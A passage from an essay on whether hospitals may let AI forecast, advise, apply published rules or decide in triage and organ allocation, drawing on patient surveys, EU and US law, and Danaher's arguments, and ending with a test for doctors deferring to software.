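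Surveys give very different results depending on what they ask. Rojahn and colleagues asked 203 Americans in 2021 whether a human or a computer should make triage decisions in an emergency room, and 92.6% wanted a human. The same people thought humans were the more likely of the two to make culturally biased decisions. Baldus, Wiesmann and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, surveyed patients at a German hospital in 2022 and 2023:

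| Use of AI | Patients in favour |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 87.2% |
| Deciding on treatment | 54.5% |
| Deciding the order in which patients are treated | 25.0% |
| Selecting which patients are treated | 17.3% |

Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues surveyed 172 British people, and 69.2% found it acceptable to use AI to allocate livers. Most expected AI to be more consistent (89%) and less biased (82%) than humans, though 73% thought it less likely to consider the details of a case. Only about one in ten said they would be less willing to donate their own organs if AI were used.

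Some of this gap comes from the questions. The Americans had to choose between a human and a computer, while the British only had to say whether AI was acceptable. The British survey also explained AI first and recruited people online, so it may have attracted those who are comfortable with technology. The task probably matters too, because ranking a waiting list sounds like applying a rule. In five studies reported in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) found that people rated AI more highly than humans at upholding moral rules already set by someone else. Participants suspected humans, but not AI, of ulterior motives. These studies were about business, so they only suggest what patients would think.

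People show some resistance even to advice from AI. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett found across four studies with 2,604 people that participants expected AI advisers to favour the greatest good overall and distrusted advisers who did. Shryock (2025), in *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds*, reports that people preferred a human adviser even when the AI gave the same advice.

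Most of these answers predate today's more capable AI systems, and attitudes may have changed. Medical Laboratory Observer's *Factors influencing public confidence in AI-driven healthcare* (2026) summarises a more recent survey of 3,000 American adults, who were 32.5% more likely to trust a medical AI if it performed at least as well as a professional. According to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, many were still uncomfortable with AI making decisions by itself.

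Public discomfort with delegating these decisions matters to a service that depends on consent. Patients who distrust how a hospital makes its decisions may stay away, and transplant services need people to donate. But public opinion doesn't prove that delegation is wrong or that a kidney ranking is fair.

### The law in late 2026

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. When a system uses health data, the exceptions generally require the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An unconscious patient can't consent, so a hospital would probably need a specific law to let software allocate its ventilators unaided.

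Santangelo and colleagues point out that Article 22 may not apply if a clinician is meaningfully involved. A token human signature is unlikely to be enough. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A court could reason the same way about a hospital that nearly always follows its software.

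The EU's AI Act classes emergency triage systems as high-risk. Developers will have to manage risks, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Hospitals will have to assign that oversight to competent staff, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in medical devices, which would include most software that recommends a treatment, they start on 2 August 2028. Until then, such software has to meet the older rules on medical devices. Since August 2026, patients have had a right to know when they are interacting directly with an AI system.

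The EU has begun to close the gap for compensation. A revised directive treats software as a product, so its producer can be liable without being at fault. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this too hard for the injured person to prove. In October 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based liability for AI, so whether a doctor or hospital was negligent still depends on national law.

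The United States has no equivalent general law, but some states regulate particular uses. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to decide whether to pay for care. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional, not the software, may deny, delay or change care as medically unnecessary, and only after considering the patient's history. The Act does not cover a hospital choosing between two patients, but it clearly distinguishes software that helps with a decision from software that makes one.

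### Testing the arguments against the four roles

The arguments have very different force depending on what the software does.

| Argument | Forecasting | Advising | Applying a published rule | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It spares people a tragic choice | No, someone still chooses | Hardly | Partly, because people choose once, in advance | Yes, but staff still carry it out |
| It treats like patients alike | Only the estimates are alike | Only if doctors follow it | Yes | Yes, if the system is stable |
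| Patients are owed reasons from someone who can answer | A doctor can give them | A doctor can, if she has reasons of her own | The rule's makers can, if patients can appeal | Nobody can |
| A machine bears no moral residue | No objection | No objection | Weak, since people adopted the rule | Applies |
| Doctors defer too readily | Applies | Applies most | Applies to exceptional cases | Nobody is left to object |
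| It spreads one set of values | Only through the choice of labels | Applies | Acceptable if a public body chose them | Applies most |

Almost none of the objections rule out using a machine to forecast. A hospital can check a forecast of sepsis against what happens, and the woman at 21 weeks can use it and still make her own decision. The exception is a forecast of what doctors would do. An intensive-care doctor who sees that 90% of colleagues would withdraw treatment has in effect been advised to withdraw it, even if the forecast looks like neutral information.

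A system that only advises does the least for the doctor, the person Danaher wants to help. She still has to choose, and she now has to worry about how it will look if she disagrees with the advice. The system therefore has to be justified by better decisions. It can improve them by pointing out a consideration she has missed, and if it did only this, without recommending anything, there would be less risk of over-reliance.

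Applying a published rule keeps much of the appeal of Danaher's argument. A transplant committee makes the tragic choice months in advance, about patients its members have never met, so no doctor has to choose between two people on the ward. There is no responsibility gap, because the committee is responsible for the weights. This approach suits the allocation of livers and ventilators, but not decisions about a pregnant woman who can speak for herself.

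Of the roles a machine could have, only deciding depends on Danaher's conclusion that nobody has to be responsible, and his own caveat makes that role hard to justify. He says that people should delegate only if they are confident that the system engages with the trade-offs in the choice. If a hospital knows which trade-offs the system should make, it can publish them and have the system apply them. Otherwise, it has little basis for confidence. Danaher would say that some choices involve more considerations than any rule could list, and that a learned system can take them all into account. That may be true, but the hospital could then check only the system's forecasts, not its values. Letting a machine decide alone is easiest to defend when nobody can act in time, but even then people could usually have agreed beforehand on what it should do.

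A hospital may also let a system move from advising to deciding without meaning to. It can test for this by recording each doctor's choice before showing them the system's recommendation. Suppose the doctors disagree with the system in 20 of 100 cases, and switch to its answer in 19 of those. They may have had good reasons, which the hospital can check by asking them to explain a sample of the switches. If they can't, the system is making the decisions, even though a doctor signs each one.
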